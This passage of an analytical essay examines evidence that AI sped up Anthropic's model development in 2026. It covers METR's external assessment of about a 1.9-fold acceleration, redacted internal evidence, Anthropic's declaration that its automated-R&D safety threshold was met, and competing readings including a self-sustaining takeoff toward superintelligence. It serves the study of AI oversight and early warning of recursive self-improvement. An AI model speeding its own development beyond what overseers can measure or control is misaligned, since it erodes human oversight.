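Opus 4.7 also came out too early to test for a feedback loop. It was released 51 days after staff first got Mythos Preview, and training a new model takes about three months. Any help from Mythos Preview would have shown up in the summer and autumn models.

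### Todd's five indicators

Todd thought that spring that an acceleration might have begun, but that it was "too early to tell". He considered four explanations for the Mythos result. It might be a fluke, perhaps because Anthropic had been behind on the index and was catching up, or it might be the product of an unusually large training run. AI might be acquiring general skills that make long tasks much easier, or it might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast.

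Todd thought the first two were the most plausible. Anthropic's researchers had estimated their uplift at about 2-fold from Opus 4.6 and 4-fold from Mythos Preview. Todd was sceptical of these figures and cited Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6-fold for Mythos Preview. That would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, so AI help on that scale could not have produced a threefold pace.

Todd named five things to watch over the next three months. Some of the evidence on them arrived later than that:

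| Indicator | What followed | Sign of acceleration? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Mythos Preview reached an 80% time horizon of about 6 hours | METR tested an early version in May, on tasks it considered unreliable for horizons above 16 hours | Unclear |
| Whether the next one or two big releases were above trend | Claude Fable 5 (June) was within a point of Epoch AI's trend, and Claude Opus 5 (July) was about 2 points below it | No |
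| Whether Anthropic's revenue kept growing about tenfold a year | Demand for AI outgrew the supply of chips, so sales depended partly on capacity | Unclear |
| Better estimates of uplift | METR studied Anthropic from inside, but nobody published a controlled experiment there | Yes, with large uncertainty |
| Whether chip prices kept rising | An H100 rented for around $2 an hour in spring and $2.74 in mid-October | Yes, if the two prices are comparable |

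At the end of July, someone with only public data should have leaned towards a one-off gain. Epoch AI's trend already included the faster pace that began in 2024, and the new releases had not risen above it. Rising chip prices were the only clear warning sign, and they can rise without any change in the pace of research.

### What Anthropic reported from May to September

In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It criticized the staff survey as weak and objected that Anthropic's argument didn't account for a possible large speed-up before AI could fully automate research. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mostly because of evidence that had appeared since the report. It recommended that Anthropic publish measures that would give earlier warning.

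Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR later read a private version that was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR used one of the private report's leading indicators to calculate a 1.97-fold speed-up in progress, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

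The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. But Anthropic's threshold was 2, so "not yet" suggested a margin that the private figures did not support. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold already.

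Anthropic's later system cards also indicated that progress was speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5-fold or more in September, and that a card for one of the company's Haiku models put it at about 1.7-fold. By the end of September, observers had good reason to think that Anthropic was progressing faster than before, although the estimates all came from the company and mostly reused the same data.

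### METR's assessment

METR published its own assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but supplied free use of its models for data analysis.

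METR got scores for Anthropic's unreleased models and the dates when most employees could first use them, so released and unreleased models can be placed on one timeline. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer.

The main conclusion is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa adds that most of the team, but not all, held this view. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

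The AECI is the main public evidence for this estimate, and METR analysed it in several ways:

| Analysis | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9× |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5–2.8× |
| Range across alternative analysis choices | 1.1–2.9× |
| Main method with models from all developers | 1.4× |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not other sources of error such as the choice of which models to include. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is therefore a better guide to the uncertainty, especially since METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

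Much of that range comes from assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks. Suppose a model gains 15 points in one year and 29 in the next, a ratio of 1.9. If each point at the upper end of the scale represents only 58% as much difficulty as a point lower down, the second gain shrinks to 17 points and the ratio to 1.1. Scores alone can't show which spacing is right. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so scores are least reliable for the newest models, which determine the new slope.

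METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. The first explanation would make 1.4 the better estimate for Anthropic itself, while the second would favour the higher figure.

The main estimate is close to the 1.86 that Anthropic reported in April from its earlier breakpoint. The steeper option, 67 points a year, would have required a gain of nearly 40 points between April and November, and the actual gain was much smaller. The agreement with the lower figure is partly luck, because in April that figure depended on a single model. But it is also partly because, in charts like this, a longer period after the break dilutes the effect of any one release.

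### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. Taken literally, it implies that a pace of 1.9 would have been about 1.2 without AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now tried far more of their ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

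The staff also used emoji reactions to rate their own productivity in informal Slack polls. On average they felt about 12 times faster with the best internal model. METR considers this very loose evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, it would not be enough to calculate how much overall progress had sped up, because that also depends on the disputed labour weight.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the other direction, from the speed-up to the uplift that would be needed to cause it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

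1. Compute for training has not sped up, so for overall progress to double, algorithms must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast as before.
2. If labour and experiment compute are about equally important, labour must speed up by the square of that, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary uplift is higher still, perhaps 10-fold.

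Cotra finds it striking that this result is so close to the 12-fold uplift in the polls. But the calculation assumes that the doubling is real and that AI is responsible for it. It shows that the two claims are compatible, and the figures would no longer match with a different labour weight.

The main dispute is over compute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But research also uses compute for experiments, and *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. Once Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

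In Tadepalli's model, borrowed from Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI multiplies labour by some factor and the company multiplies research compute by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by that share gives 44%.

This argument relies on an incentive, not on records of how Anthropic used its chips. AI arguably also deserves some credit for the extra compute if Anthropic bought it because AI had made researchers more productive. But whether Tadepalli is right matters a great deal for a forecast, because a speed-up that needs research compute to grow as fast as AI's uplift would fade when chips ran short, even if the models kept getting better at research.

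### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A software-driven takeoff should appear first in algorithmic efficiency, and bottlenecks would determine how long it could last. So the public got the index, which is the measure most likely to look the same in different regimes, without the measures that would distinguish those regimes.

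METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also notes that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

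The redacted evidence does not necessarily settle the matter. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Mowshowitz reads the redactions as a sign that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true of the overall speed-up, since METR relied on more than the index. It is less convincing for AI's 80% share, which remained a guess even with access to all the material.

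### The threshold decision

Anthropic had changed its safety policy by July. According to Cotra, a company-wide threshold now applies when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In early November Anthropic disclosed in its S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It said it had based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

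In April, seven months earlier, the company had estimated that doubling its pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing. The uplift its staff reported then only tripled, from 4-fold to 12-fold. Either the estimate was too pessimistic about how much extra labour would help, or something besides uplift contributed to the speed-up.

The decision is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company can meet a threshold that covers expected progress without measuring anything new. The announcement mostly shows what Anthropic's managers believed about their next models. Their belief deserves some weight because they had seen forecasts that outsiders had not. But Anthropic explicitly declined to base the decision on current models, so the decision does not confirm METR's estimate.

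### Four explanations for the same data

Cotra and Mowshowitz lean towards reading the acceleration as an early takeoff. In their view, AI speeds up research, and the resulting models speed it up further. Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's findings give this reading some support. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Researchers also told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon contribute significantly to model training on its own, though it could not yet do so in the most important parts.

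But a takeoff requires a rate that keeps rising, and METR's main estimate compares only two rates, one before October 2025 and one after. The sequence of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 is weak evidence of a continuing rise, because the first figure is a minimum and all three have wide margins of error and rely on overlapping data.

The uplift polls allow another rough check. Reported uplift tripled between April and October. At METR's estimated pace, the index would have gained about 14 points in that time, so output per researcher rose about 8% with each point. By the condition from Cunningham and colleagues, a self-sustaining loop needs about 15% per point. The polls therefore do not show a loop past that threshold, though they are poor data and the 15% assumes returns to research of about 1.

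A one-off gain was the best explanation in July but had become much less likely by November. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos, with no change of pace before or after. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and METR also found that those models made a lasting change more plausible. If Anthropic's internal scores are accurate, a one-off gain is therefore unlikely.

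The third possibility is that the measurements exaggerate a small change. The 1.1 at the bottom of METR's range would be hard to distinguish from no acceleration. METR's November results on time horizons, which use different tasks, showed fast growth but no clear speed-up during 2026. But METR saw other evidence inside the company and still settled on about 2, so a pure measurement effect seems unlikely, though a true figure well below 1.9 seems plausible.

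Finally, the change may be limited to Anthropic, as the catch-up explanation holds. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, about when, according to Epoch AI, frontier progress accelerated by 90%, and METR accepts that a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could inflate its estimate. Google DeepMind's report of a steady pace in October also fits this explanation. The explanation can't easily account for METR's view that AI caused most of the current speed-up, unless AI now makes catching up easier.

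The most likely reading combines parts of several of these. Anthropic's pace probably rose by between 1.4 and 2 times. Catching up and new training methods probably mattered most at first, and AI contributed much more by the autumn. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so even a rise of 1.4 times would be more than an informed forecaster expected.

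### How long recognition took

Counting from October 2025, the main events came after these delays:

| Event | Date | Months after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Staff get an early Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 5 |
| First public flag, in the Mythos Preview system card | 7 April 2026 | 6 |
| Anthropic's August risk report puts the speed-up below 2 | August 2026 | 10 |
| First outside estimate, from METR | 5 November 2026 | 13 |
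| Anthropic declares its threshold met | 10 November 2026 | 13 |

The basic delay formula gives about six months for detecting a doubling, which is when the first flag appeared. The match is a coincidence, because the test needs several unusual models and in April there was only one. With realistic allowances for correlated errors and an unknown break date, the formula gives 12 months, close to the 13 months that an outside estimate took.

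METR would probably have needed longer without Anthropic's cooperation, because it relied on the unreleased models to rule out a single jump. In November, an observer limited to public releases could still have defended the single-jump explanation. The starting date is also an estimate. If the change actually came with Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, the two main delays shrink to about four and a half months and eleven and a half months.

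At 1.9 times the old pace, 13 months produced about 25 months' worth of progress. Someone who had kept to the old trend until METR published would have been about a year behind. They would then have had a best estimate of 2, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and no public data on the algorithms that were supposed to have improved.
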